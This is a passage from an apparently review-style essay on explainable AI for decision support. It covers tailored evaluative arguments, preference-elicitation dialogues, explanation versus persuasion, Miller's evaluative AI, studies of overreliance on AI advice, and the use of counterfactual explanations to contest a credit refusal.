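When a system does know a person's weights, it can use them to decide which reasons to mention and in what order. Carenini and Moore, in *A Strategy for Generating Evaluative Arguments*, describe a method for writing *evaluative arguments*, short texts arguing that something is good or bad for a particular reader. It starts from an additive value model of the reader's preferences, with values from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) on each criterion. To compare two options, it measures the strength of each criterion as its weight times the difference in value, an idea adapted from Klein. For a single option, the strength is

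w × max(v, 1 − v)

where w is the weight and v is the value. An important criterion is therefore a strong reason if the option does either very well or very badly on it. The text mentions a criterion only if its strength is greater than μ + kσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the strengths of comparable criteria. The designer chooses k, and a higher k makes the text shorter.

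*An Empirical Study of the Influence of User Tailoring* (Carenini and Moore, 2001) presents two texts that this method produced about the same house for different readers. One reader cared more than twice as much about location as about quality. That reader's text began with the location and mentioned the easy access to shops. The other text began with the quality of the house, described it as excellent instead of good, and mentioned its Victorian style, which was that reader's favourite. Both texts included the drawback that the street had heavy traffic.

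The order of the reasons follows textbook advice on how to argue. The claim comes first. Among the pros, the strongest goes first and the second strongest goes last. The cons come before the pros if the reader already knows about them, and after the pros otherwise. The weak cons go at the beginning and end of the list of cons, and the strong ones go in the middle, where they have the least effect. Carenini and Moore designed the method for "honest and balanced arguments", but this last rule does not seem to make an argument more balanced.

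Picking out the strongest reasons can also produce an argument that doesn't support its own conclusion. In the earlier example of two candidates, x wins narrowly. With k = 1, the text would mention only biology, and the reader wouldn't learn that y was better at anything. With k = 0, it would mention biology, chemistry and diagnosis. A reader who took these to be all the reasons should prefer y, because y's advantages in chemistry and diagnosis together outweigh x's advantage in biology by 130 points to 126. *Generating Explanations to Justify Choice* criticises Klein and Shortliffe's threshold on similar grounds, and instead looks for the fewest reasons that outweigh everything on the other side.

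### Does tailoring make a difference?

Carenini and Moore tested their method on people choosing houses. Each participant filled in a questionnaire about their preferences, explored a set of houses on a computer and picked four favourites. The system then invented a new house to suit that participant. Some people read an argument for it that was tailored to their preferences, some read one written for an imaginary buyer who cared about everything equally, and others only learned that the house was on the market. Carenini's *Evaluating User-Tailored Evaluative Arguments* adds a fourth group, who read a tailored but wordier argument. Everyone could see all the facts about the new house in graphical form.

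Each group had ten people. Afterwards they rated the new house and their favourites, and the researchers calculated how many standard deviations the new house's rating was above the average rating of the favourites.

| Argument | Average liking for the new house | p-value for the difference from the top row |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored and concise | 0.88 | |
| Untailored and concise | 0.33 | 0.04 |
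| None | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Tailored and wordy | 0.05 | 0.02 |

This suggests that tailoring works only if the text is short. But the groups were very small, and the researchers found no significant differences on their other measures, such as whether people added the new house to their favourites. The later journal article, *Generating and evaluating evaluative arguments* (Carenini and Moore, 2006), reports stronger evidence for the effect of conciseness than for tailoring. It describes the benefit of tailoring as "only marginally confirmed", though it notes that other researchers had since found further support for it.

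### Letting the reader choose the depth

Two people with the same preferences may still want different amounts of explanation. In *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations*, Fan and Toni (2022) distinguish between *lean explanations*, which name the goals that an option meets, and *argumentative explanations*, which show the reasoning that makes it a good choice. Lean explanations are for people who don't need or want to know how the system decides.

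In one example, a financial adviser recommends bonds to a client who wants stability and low risk. The lean explanation is that bonds meet both goals. The explanation would still be lean if the adviser added that bonds are stable because they provide a regular income and low-risk because they are diverse, since this only adds facts about bonds. An argumentative explanation takes the form of a dispute in which one side proposes bonds, the other questions whether they meet the two goals, and the first side shows that they do.

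There is little to dispute when bonds meet every goal. But suppose the client also wants growth, which only shares provide, and has ranked it below stability. The opponent can now object that bonds don't provide growth, and the proponent has to reply that the client cares more about stability. A client who has second thoughts about that ranking can see where to object. An explanation that listed only the goals bonds meet would leave out growth.

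Fan and Toni prove that, by each of several criteria, an option is good exactly when its proponent can answer every objection without self-contradiction. They also show that the lean explanation can be extracted from the argumentative one. A system could therefore show the lean explanation first and the argumentative one on request, and the two would always be consistent.

### When the explanation changes the preference

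All these methods adapt the explanation to fixed preferences. The watch seller in the first section had a harder task, because the customer's preferences changed during the conversation. The shop had four watches, and the customer at first wanted a small, white, fashionable steel one at a low price.

| Watch | Size | Material | Price (euros) | Colour | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Small | Steel | 450 | Red | Classical |
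| b | Big | Leather | 300 | White | Fashionable |
| c | Medium | Steel | 320 | Pink | Classical |
| d | Small | Leather | 390 | Pink | Sporty |

The seller first recommended watch b, citing its price, colour and style, and then defended it against watch c on price alone. Ouerdane notes that these are different kinds of explanation, since the first compares b with all the other watches and the second compares two watches on one criterion. The seller switched to c after the customer questioned the guarantee in the prices, dismissed the remaining difference as too small and decided on a classical style.

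We can see which objection mattered by counting the criteria on which each watch is better.

| Stage | b is better on | c is better on |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Price, colour, style | Size, material |
| After the price objection | Colour, style | Size, material |
| After the change of style | Colour | Size, material, style |

The price objection only produces a tie. The change of style would have been enough on its own, because c would then have won by three criteria to two. If the customer later asks why the recommendation changed, the seller should mention style first.

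The case for the new recommendation is also weaker than it looks. Like c, watch a is steel and classical. It is smaller than c, as the customer wanted, but it costs 130 euros more, and the customer hasn't said whether they prefer red or pink. On a simple count of the customer's preferences, a and c are tied. The seller should have asked whether a smaller watch was worth the extra money.

### Rules for the conversation

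A program needs rules to handle such objections, which a human seller can handle by intuition. Ouerdane proposes using argument schemes and the questions that challenge them, known as *critical questions*. The seller's first argument follows the pattern "b is better on most criteria, so b is better overall". We can ask whether the facts are right, whether each difference is large enough to count, whether the preferences are still current and whether all the criteria are equally important. The customer raised the first three points. Each requires a different repair, such as correcting a price or replacing a preference, so the system must identify which one the user has in mind.

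*A Dialogue Game for Recommendation with Adaptive Preference Models* (Labreuche, Maudet and colleagues, 2015) sets out a full protocol for dialogue between the system and the user. The system can assert a comparison, ask about one, give its reasons or ask for the user's. The user can accept a comparison, contradict it, ask why or give reasons. After each exchange, the system records what the user said and switches to the simplest preference model that can use it. The system starts by counting criteria. If the user says that some criteria are especially important, it adds weights, and if the user says that an option is bad on some criterion, it also considers the size of differences.

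In their example, a user wants to rank four bikes for a city's sharing scheme. The system first ranks them b, a, c, d. The user prefers a to b because a is better on price and weight, which are very important. The system therefore counts these two criteria double. This puts a above b but also moves d from last place to first. When the system asks whether d is better than a, the user says no, because d is bad on looks, gears and size. The system then gives a bike triple credit for beating another on a criterion where the other is bad. The user accepts the new ranking, which is a, b, c, d.

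The bikes' final scores are 18, 16, 14 and 12. The system has taken every objection into account, but its ranking still depends partly on numbers the user didn't provide. The user never said that an important criterion should count double or a bad value triple, and if a bad value counted only double, d would finish ahead of c.

Labreuche and colleagues prove that the conversation always ends, after at most

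7|P| + 2|O|(|O| − 1) + 1

moves, where |P| is the number of statements that make up the user's preferences and |O| is the number of options. For the bikes, the limit is well over 200 moves, although the example takes only 17. They also prove that the conversation ends with a recommendation that matches the user's preferences, provided that one of the system's models fits the user and the user responds consistently.

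These proofs assume that the user's preferences don't change, so they don't cover the watch customer, who first said that a fashionable style is better than a classical one and now says the opposite. Under the protocol's rules, the system would find the two statements inconsistent and give up.

### Taking conclusions back

To continue the conversation, the system has to be able to withdraw conclusions. In classical logic, new information never overturns a valid conclusion, but in everyday reasoning it can. If we know that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that Tweety flies, but we change our minds when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Ouerdane and colleagues argue that decision support needs this everyday kind of reasoning, called *non-monotonic* reasoning, because people revise their preferences and goals as they go along.

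The system shouldn't withdraw more conclusions than it has to, though. It can use preferential reducts, the minimal sets of statements that force a conclusion, to determine which ones to keep. A conclusion still holds as long as the user agrees with every statement in at least one of its reducts. In the earlier hotel example, suppose the traveller withdraws the statement that G is at least as good as F. The system can no longer conclude that G is at least as good as D, but it can still conclude that G is at least as good as A.

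A contradiction is harder to handle when the user hasn't withdrawn the earlier statement. The user may have made a mistake, changed their mind or expressed a preference that the model can't represent. Ouerdane suggests several responses, including finding the smallest sets of statements that conflict, switching to a different model and asking the user to explain. Deleting the older statement would work for the watch customer, but it would be wrong for someone whose taste in style depends on the price. In 2022 Ouerdane was still working on combining these parts into a single system, and nobody had tested the protocol with users.

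### What can an explanation be true to?

If preferences change during the conversation, it isn't obvious which ones an explanation should match. Ouerdane, Maudet and Tsoukias write that a decision maker's values may be "either faithfully represented or critically constructed". On the first view, the customer may have wanted a classical watch all along without realising it, so the seller's appeal to style was unsound from the start. On the second, the customer formed this preference while talking to the seller, so the appeal to style was sound when the seller made it and became unsound once the preference formed.

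A system can't tell which of these happened, because the customer would say the same words in both cases. But it can make its explanation sound with respect to a definite list of statements, show the user the list, and check that they still agree with it. This standard is weaker than being true to what the person really wants, but both sides can check it. However, people may agree with a statement only because the system persuaded them to.

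### Explaining or persuading?

The watch conversation ends with a recommendation for a watch that costs slightly more than the one first recommended. A seller who wanted that outcome could have prompted the same objections, even though the exchange doesn't look like manipulation because the customer raised every one.

Carenini argues that the right amount of persuasion depends on the situation. An advertiser wants people to like the product as much as possible. A doctor may want to make a patient slightly more enthusiastic about a treatment they have already chosen, so that the patient keeps taking it. A pure adviser should only bring people's opinion of an option to the level their own preferences imply.

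By this standard, the concise tailored argument, which was the most effective in the house experiment, may have been too persuasive. Participants who read it reported an average liking of 0.88 for the new house, while their preference models predicted 0.64. The other three groups liked the house less than predicted, by 0.22 to 0.49. None of these gaps was significant at the 5% level, so the evidence is only suggestive. People who read the tailored argument also spent less time exploring other houses afterwards than people who read no argument (2 minutes 44 seconds versus 3 minutes 56 seconds). The argument may have saved them some work or made them stop looking too soon.

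Other studies suggest that people may like an explanation for reasons that have little to do with how much it helps them. Ouerdane describes an evaluation in which 40 people, half of them medical staff, rated explanations of how a program had labelled parts of an image. They cared a great deal about brevity and the order of the items, both of which a persuader can easily adjust. In the earlier experiment with wavy lines, many people thought they understood an AI that they could barely predict. Neither study was about personal choices. A direct test would have to follow people long enough to find out whether they were still happy with what they chose.

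As a safeguard, Carenini proposes testing different versions of an argument and comparing how much people like the option with what their preference model predicts. For the houses, a text somewhat longer than the concise one might have made the two match. But this test treats the preferences people had before the argument as the correct ones. If people construct their preferences during the conversation, liking a house more than the model predicted could be a genuine change of mind.

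It may be easier to check the argument itself. In a footnote, Carenini and Moore explain how to adapt their method to push readers beyond their own preferences by exaggerating the pros and including only weak cons or none. An auditor with access to the preference model could look for these changes. Designers could also put the strongest con first instead of hiding it in the middle, and show all the facts beside the text, as the house experiment did.

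None of this would detect a system that changes what people want by making only true and relevant points. It might help if the system also argued for the other side, as Cailloux and Endriss suggested for elections. If the customer still wants a classical watch after hearing the best case for the fashionable one, the new preference is more likely to be their own.

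## Does respecting expertise mean giving evidence instead of a recommendation?

If a system argues for both sides, it may not need to recommend anything. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two imaginary friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. In a survey during one of Miller's talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But most decision-support systems recommend an option and then defend it, as Bluster does.

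Miller argues that this suits experts badly. A doctor who disagrees with a recommended diagnosis can ask why the system ranked another one lower, but gets no help working out whether the other one might be right. The doctor can only accept or reject the recommendation. Miller's alternative, *evaluative AI*, usually makes no recommendation. It may rule out unlikely options, and it gives the evidence for and against whichever option the decision maker wants to examine.

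Miller thinks this is closer to how experts reason, since they tend to think of a likely answer quickly and then test it. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, those who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The trainees who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

### Do explanations stop people from following bad advice?

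Miller proposed this because explanations had not reliably reduced overreliance. In some earlier experiments they made no difference, and in others they made people more likely to follow wrong advice, perhaps because few people read them closely.

Wrong advice can persuade people to abandon correct answers. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people questions about planning meals for diabetes. In 203 cases, the AI suggested a wrong answer after a participant had answered correctly, and in 94 of these the participant switched to a wrong answer. Giving one group questions that prompted them to reflect on the AI's advice did not significantly improve their accuracy.

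Explanations seem to help with some tasks and not others. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing pattern to find. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. When they also saw an explanation, their accuracy was about the same (48.8%), but they were more confident. In a second study with 100 people, no kind of extra information was significantly better than the AI's answer alone.

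The third study had 20 people in each group and used ten logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on six of them.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
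| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations clearly helped here, probably because a verbal argument is easier to check against the question than a description of a visual pattern. But people who read the explanations still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference.

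The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis that AI agents update automatically. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report a gain of 0.53 over people alone. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, they found a loss of 0.35 compared with the better of people alone and the AI alone. This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation. The explanations may not have caused this, because the experiments differed in many other ways. Still, Miller's low opinion of explanations now looks somewhat overstated.

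### Evidence for and against a diagnosis

Miller illustrates evaluative AI with a mock-up for diagnosing a mark on a patient's skin. The system highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses. The doctor selects one of these, basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer. The system lists the evidence for it: the mark is on the patient's back, has a typical colour, shows scarring and sometimes bleeds. It also lists the evidence against it: the mark is asymmetrical, itches and has recently changed colour. The doctor can then examine melanoma in the same way before deciding. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin cancer.

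A system can calculate how strongly each sign counts for or against a diagnosis. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called the *weight of evidence*:

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

Here h is the diagnosis and x is the sign. The weight is positive if the sign is more common with the diagnosis than without it, and negative if it is less common.

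Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of basal cell carcinomas bleed but only 10% of other marks do. The ratio is 4, so the weight of bleeding, the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, is +2. If 10% of the carcinomas itch and 20% of other marks do, the weight of itching is −1. We can add the weights if the two signs are independent both among carcinomas and among other marks. The total of +1 means the signs together double the odds of carcinoma.

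However, doubling the odds may not make the diagnosis likely. If one in five marks seen at the clinic is a carcinoma, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2, and the mark is still probably something else. A display that shows only the weights is therefore sound but incomplete, and could lead a doctor to overestimate the chance of a rare disease.

The doctor may also know that some of the evidence is irrelevant. Le and colleagues give the example of dense hair around a mark, which might carry a high weight in the model but which a clinician should ignore. A doctor can easily ignore such a sign when the system lists each one separately.

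Miller acknowledges that the framework doesn't help people work out what they value. It therefore seems better suited to diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, than to choosing a hotel.

### Testing the idea on house prices

Le and colleagues tested this approach on 302 members of the public, who judged whether the price of a house was low, medium or high. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence about it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third group saw the evidence for and against all three price levels, also without the prediction. The model was wrong about six of the 12 houses.

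| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence about the hidden prediction | Evidence about all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Average time in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score rewards people for being confident when they are right and unsure when they are wrong. The third group scored best and took no longer than the others. Hiding the prediction without giving evidence about the alternatives didn't help. In a follow-up study, people shown evidence this way often ignored it because they couldn't tell what it was evidence for.

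Still, withholding a recommendation doesn't protect people from misleading evidence. The third group chose the model's wrong answer more than half the time without ever seeing it. The model's answer is usually the one with the most evidence in its favour, so people who see only the evidence are likely to choose it too. For one house, the evidence pointed so clearly to a medium price that everyone chose it, although the correct answer was high.

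### The same accuracy but different mistakes

Two people can be equally accurate while making different kinds of mistakes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, examined this with 290 people, who looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. The AI's advice was right 70% of the time. There were five groups:

- no AI
- a recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation
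- a recommendation with a tool for exploring other interpretations
- evidence to explore, with no recommendation

Benk and Miller used *signal detection theory*, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from how much evidence they need before saying yes. Let H be the share of real themes that a person spots, and F the share of absent themes that they wrongly report. Then

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

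threshold: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. Someone who spots 80% of real themes and wrongly reports 20% of absent ones has a sensitivity of 1.68 and a neutral threshold of 0. Someone who spots 90% and wrongly reports 34% has the same sensitivity but a threshold of −0.44. If half the themes are real, their accuracy is almost the same (80% and 78%), but the second person raises far more false alarms.

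Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the five groups. The thresholds did.

| Support | Threshold compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and exploration | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations create a hidden bias and that evidence alone avoids it. The first claim is well supported, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. The second claim is less certain. The evidence group's threshold was 0.09 below that of the group with no AI, a gap they treat as no difference, but it was only 0.10 above that of the group with a plain recommendation.

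The shift also wasn't clearly harmful. People without AI were very cautious, with an estimated threshold of 1.16, so the recommendations moved people towards neutral. A lower threshold would be worrying in a criminal investigation, where a false alarm could mean accusing an innocent person, but it might be an improvement in screening for a serious disease.

The evidence group also took much longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

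### What changes under time pressure?

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested AI support for treating badly injured children, when doctors may not have 20 seconds to spare. In the study, 35 surgeons and other medical staff worked through 12 cases based on real emergencies. For each case, participants listened to a spoken report lasting about a minute and a half, then had 30 seconds to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases they had no AI support. In others, a display collected the findings as they came in and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the rest, the same display also made recommendations at the end, a quarter of which were wrong.

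The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no support. With information alone, they were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither kind of support slowed people down.

The difference between the two displays favours recommendations, but it could be due to chance. The recommendations probably don't account for the whole improvement either. The displays were identical until the report ended, yet answers that people settled on before then were right 64% of the time when a recommendation was coming and 55% when it wasn't. Part of this gap may arise because the figures leave out people who changed their answers later. After a correct recommendation appeared, only 15 of 306 decisions changed from wrong to right.

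The bigger difficulty was that people decided early. They gave about half of their first answers before hearing the results of the physical examination, and in about a third of cases they had moved on before the recommendation appeared. Mastrianni and colleagues also describe experiments suggesting that people in a hurry stick with whichever came first, the AI's advice or their own answer. In another experiment with time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice before deciding were faster than those who saw it afterwards, and about as accurate. But none of these earlier experiments involved experts.

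### Checking a prediction against the video

Clinicians at a Norwegian hospital had more time. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports an 18-month study of the development of a system that predicts a baby's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Specialists can usually diagnose this movement disorder confidently only when a child is between one and two years old. Three clinicians tried the system on nine babies and saw each prediction only after they had decided on further treatment.

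The developers expected the clinicians to ask how the model worked, and began by showing them only the predicted risk. For the second baby this was 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked to see what in the video had led to this prediction. The developers had also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying a ten-second clip until they all saw the same thing. So the developers added a graph of the predicted risk for every five seconds of video.

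The clinicians used the graph to decide which parts of the video to watch again. The third baby had an overall risk of 8%, with a peak near the end. They replayed the end, noticed a clenched fist and decided that, without other signs, it was probably a coincidence. For the eighth baby, the system predicted a risk of 76%, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. One of them watched the video again and did another assessment of the baby's movements, and the baby did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the child more closely.

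Sporsem and colleagues interpret this as evaluative AI because it let clinicians compare the prediction with their own assessment. But the system mixed the two approaches, since it made a prediction and did not list evidence for and against it. The graph also showed when the predicted risk was high but not why. One clinician felt able to "compare what I see with what the model sees", but nothing in the graph showed that the model had responded to the fist. The study doesn't report which babies turned out to have cerebral palsy, so we can't tell whether the system improved the clinicians' judgement.

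### Commenting on the user's own plan

A system can also respond to the decision maker's reasoning. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people, most of them experienced investors, to manage an imaginary portfolio of funds. One assistant recommended funds to buy or sell. The other asked them to write down their plan and reasons, then commented on risks and gaps.

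| | Recommendations | Comments on the user's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes | 8.6 | 17.5 |
| Average increase in countries represented | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Felt confident in their decision | 86% | 67% |
| Said the assistant gave them new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Found the assistant helpful | 71% | 81% |

People were evenly split over which assistant they preferred. The comments seemed to help them spread their investments over more countries, while the recommendations did slightly more to balance industries. With so few participants, these differences may mean little, and Reicherts and colleagues did not test them for significance. With the second assistant, people spent nearly half their time writing the plan. An investor who already has a plan may find this worthwhile, but a beginner may not have much to write.

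### Do experts need something different?

Most of the evidence comes from people who aren't experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, criticises the field's dependence on members of the public recruited online. These participants may not be typical. In the 2026 meta-analysis, online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did. About a third of the studies examined in the review also used a simulated AI.

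Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but this knowledge did not affect their thresholds. They conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the hidden bias as novices. But their experts were members of the public who knew more about word puzzles, so the result may not apply to forensic analysts.

Professionals sometimes rely too little on AI advice. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged an X-ray before seeing the AI's advice tended not to use it, even though the AI was more accurate. Evidence-based support is mainly meant to reduce overreliance, and it could make underreliance worse.

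Seniority may matter too. In the emergency study, one surgical trainee worried that they would be afraid to go against the AI, while a senior surgeon trusted colleagues more because their training was familiar. But these are individual comments, and accuracy was not clearly associated with being in training.

Experts may also find a recommendation useless because they already know what it tells them. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed six intensive care teams, and had 25 physicians think aloud while treating simulated cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They tested eight kinds of information, including unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done and a recommended plan. The physicians valued information that added to what they knew and fitted what they were trying to do. Sivaraman and colleagues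 recommend concentrating on decisions where doctors vary and must use discretion. On this view, designers should find out which part of a decision is difficult before considering whether to recommend anything.

### What if the system is better than the person?

The obvious objection to withholding a recommendation is that users may lose good advice. In the 2024 meta-analysis, when people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from a single set of experiments. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also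 better at judging when to overrule the AI.

The house-price experiment can be used to estimate when the objection applies. Evidence about all the options reduced agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points and with correct ones by about 7. This helped overall because the model was wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, the advantage would disappear once the model was right about 76% of the time. With a model that was right 95% of the time, people who saw its predictions would respond appropriately in 79% of cases, compared with 74% for those who saw only evidence. These figures overstate how well the evidence group would do, because rejecting a wrong price counts as appropriate even if the person then picks the other wrong one.

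The other experiments that compared evidence with recommendations used similarly weak advice, which was right 70% of the time for the word puzzles and 75% for the injured children, so we can learn little from them about what happens when a system is much better than its user. If the system were right 95% of the time, both groups in the example would do far worse than someone who accepted every prediction.

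Miller responds by limiting the proposal to important, infrequent decisions for which a person is accountable and has time to think, and accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made at scale. A system that is more accurate on average may also lack information about the case at hand, such as what the patient wants. The doctor then needs to know which information the system used, and a recommendation alone doesn't show this.

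Designers can also combine the two approaches. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate decisions on the visual puzzles would have been if the system had decided only when its preferred answer was much more likely than the next, and people had decided the rest. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when people made every decision and could see the AI's probabilities. The calculation used existing answers, so the combined approach still needs a proper test.

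Adding evidence to a recommendation may not be enough to offset its influence. In Benk and Miller's experiment, the recommendation still affected people's thresholds when they had a tool for exploring other interpretations. Reicherts and colleagues describe a more encouraging study of airline pilots, who relied less on bad advice when a system highlighted relevant information throughout the decision than when it recommended an airport. The pilots decided faster when the system did both.

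When clinicians see the prediction probably matters as well. The clinicians in Norway formed their own opinion before they saw it, so it could not influence their first assessment. An emergency team can't always wait that long. To be useful, a recommendation would have to arrive earlier, when the system has less information and is more likely to be wrong.

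## What does a person need in order to contest a decision?

So far, the person asking for an explanation has usually been the one making the decision, but the person it affects may have more reason to object. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, trained a model on 800 German credit records. It refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. They chose this case because no other refused applicant was as close to approval. It isn't typical, but it is a good test of what an explanation can do for someone with a complaint. The applicant is called Lena here, and her other details are imaginary.

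Lena could ask what to change before she applies again, and a useful answer would give her *recourse*. She could instead contest the decision by arguing that the bank made a mistake and should reverse it. Or she could ask whether the bank should be using this model at all. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call an answer to that question *justification*. It concerns all applicants, and the bank and its experts have to provide it. They would struggle to justify this model, because it was right about 68% of test cases, while a bank that approved everybody would have been right about 70%. But the model's overall accuracy doesn't settle whether it was right about Lena.

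Recourse assumes that the refusal was correct, so following good advice should change the facts as well as the decision. If Lena paid off a debt, she would be more likely to repay the new loan, and the bank would have a reason to approve it. Borrowing another 38 would get her approved without making her a safer customer. Someone who contests a refusal believes that the facts already support approval. The bank may be less helpful to that person because, as Huang and Grote point out, admitting a mistake could reduce trust in it or expose it to legal claims.

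### Three ways to judge the refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues compare the bank's actual decision with two standards. Let y be 1 if Lena would repay the loan and 0 if she wouldn't. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with her features, x, repays. The bank's rule is to lend if this probability is above a threshold, τ, which reflects how much risk it accepts. Suppose τ is 80%. The bank doesn't know the true probability, so it uses a model's estimate, p̂. Its record of her features, x̃, may also contain errors.

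| Decision | Approve if | Lena's case |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted by the true state | y = 1 | She would repay, so approve |
| Warranted by her features | p(x) > τ | 85% of such people repay, so approve |
| Actually made | p̂(x̃) > τ | The model's estimate is 74%, so refuse |

A decision is *normatively contestable* if it differs from what the true state warrants, and *epistemically contestable* if it differs from what the features warrant. The bank's refusal of Lena's loan is both. If only 75% of people with her features repaid, and she would have been one of them, the refusal would be only normatively contestable, because it would follow the bank's policy correctly. If 85% repaid but Lena was going to default, it would be only epistemically contestable, a mistake that happened to save the bank money. Nobody will find out whether she would have repaid, because she never gets the loan.

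Lena can use this framework to hold the bank to its own standards. This helps in negotiation, where most of these disputes end, because the bank can't easily reject principles it has already adopted. But she can't use it to argue that an 80% threshold is too cautious, or that the bank shouldn't consider where she lives. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such ethical objections can be valid but leave them to other research.

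### What can an explanation prove?

Researchers have often assumed that explanations help people contest decisions by revealing model behaviour that conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that even if common sense is right, the conflict shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant's case.

Lena's counterfactual conflicts with the intuition that nearly identical people should get the same decision. If that intuition is correct here, the model is wrong about either 1,344 or 1,382. But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382, in which case her refusal is right. A slight variation on an example from their proofs shows how this can happen. Suppose a bank gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 that equals their true probability of repayment, and the approval threshold is 50%. For scores below 0.5, the model's estimate is twice the score. An applicant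 with a score of 0.2 gets an estimate of 40% and is correctly refused, while an applicant with a score of 0.26 gets 52% and is wrongly approved. The first applicant has found a real error, but it favours the second applicant.

LIME, which approximates the model near an applicant with a weighted sum, provides even weaker evidence. For Lena, it gives the loan amount a positive weight, which implies that asking for more money makes her a safer borrower. If that is wrong and LIME's approximation is close enough, some of the model's probabilities must be wrong, but its decisions may all be correct. In the same example, the model's estimate for scores of 0.5 and above is 2 minus twice the score, so it falls as the score rises. An applicant with a score of 0.6 gets an estimate of 80% when the true probability is 60%. Yet the model correctly approves everyone with a score between 0.5 and 0.7.

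An anchor is a rule that nearly always leads to the model's decision, and it may conflict with a rule of thumb such as "approve anyone with enough savings". Freiesleben and colleagues show that the applicant's own decision can still be right, but their argument has a gap, because the applicant in their proof doesn't meet the conditions of the rule of thumb. If a refused applicant did meet them, and the rule had no exceptions, the refusal would have to be wrong. But these rules do have exceptions. Large debts can outweigh good savings, for instance, so meeting the conditions doesn't prove that a refusal was wrong. A sufficient reason doesn't help much either, because it can guarantee that the classifier refuses everyone with missed payments, but not that it is right to do so.

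Lena's counterfactual also gives her a better argument than this analysis suggests. A person isn't more likely to repay a loan because it is larger. So if the bank stands by its approval at 1,382, it should accept that she deserved approval at 1,344. It can defend the refusal only by admitting that approving the larger loan would be a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues make a similar argument about errors in an applicant's file, saying that a bank could resist only by questioning its own model.

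The counterfactual is surely enough for someone to look at Lena's case again, though it may not prove that she should get the loan. Huang and Grote distinguish between evidence strong enough to trigger a review and evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. Their definition of contestability requires only the first, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask about the second. This difference explains much of their apparent disagreement about whether counterfactuals are useful.

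### When equally good models disagree

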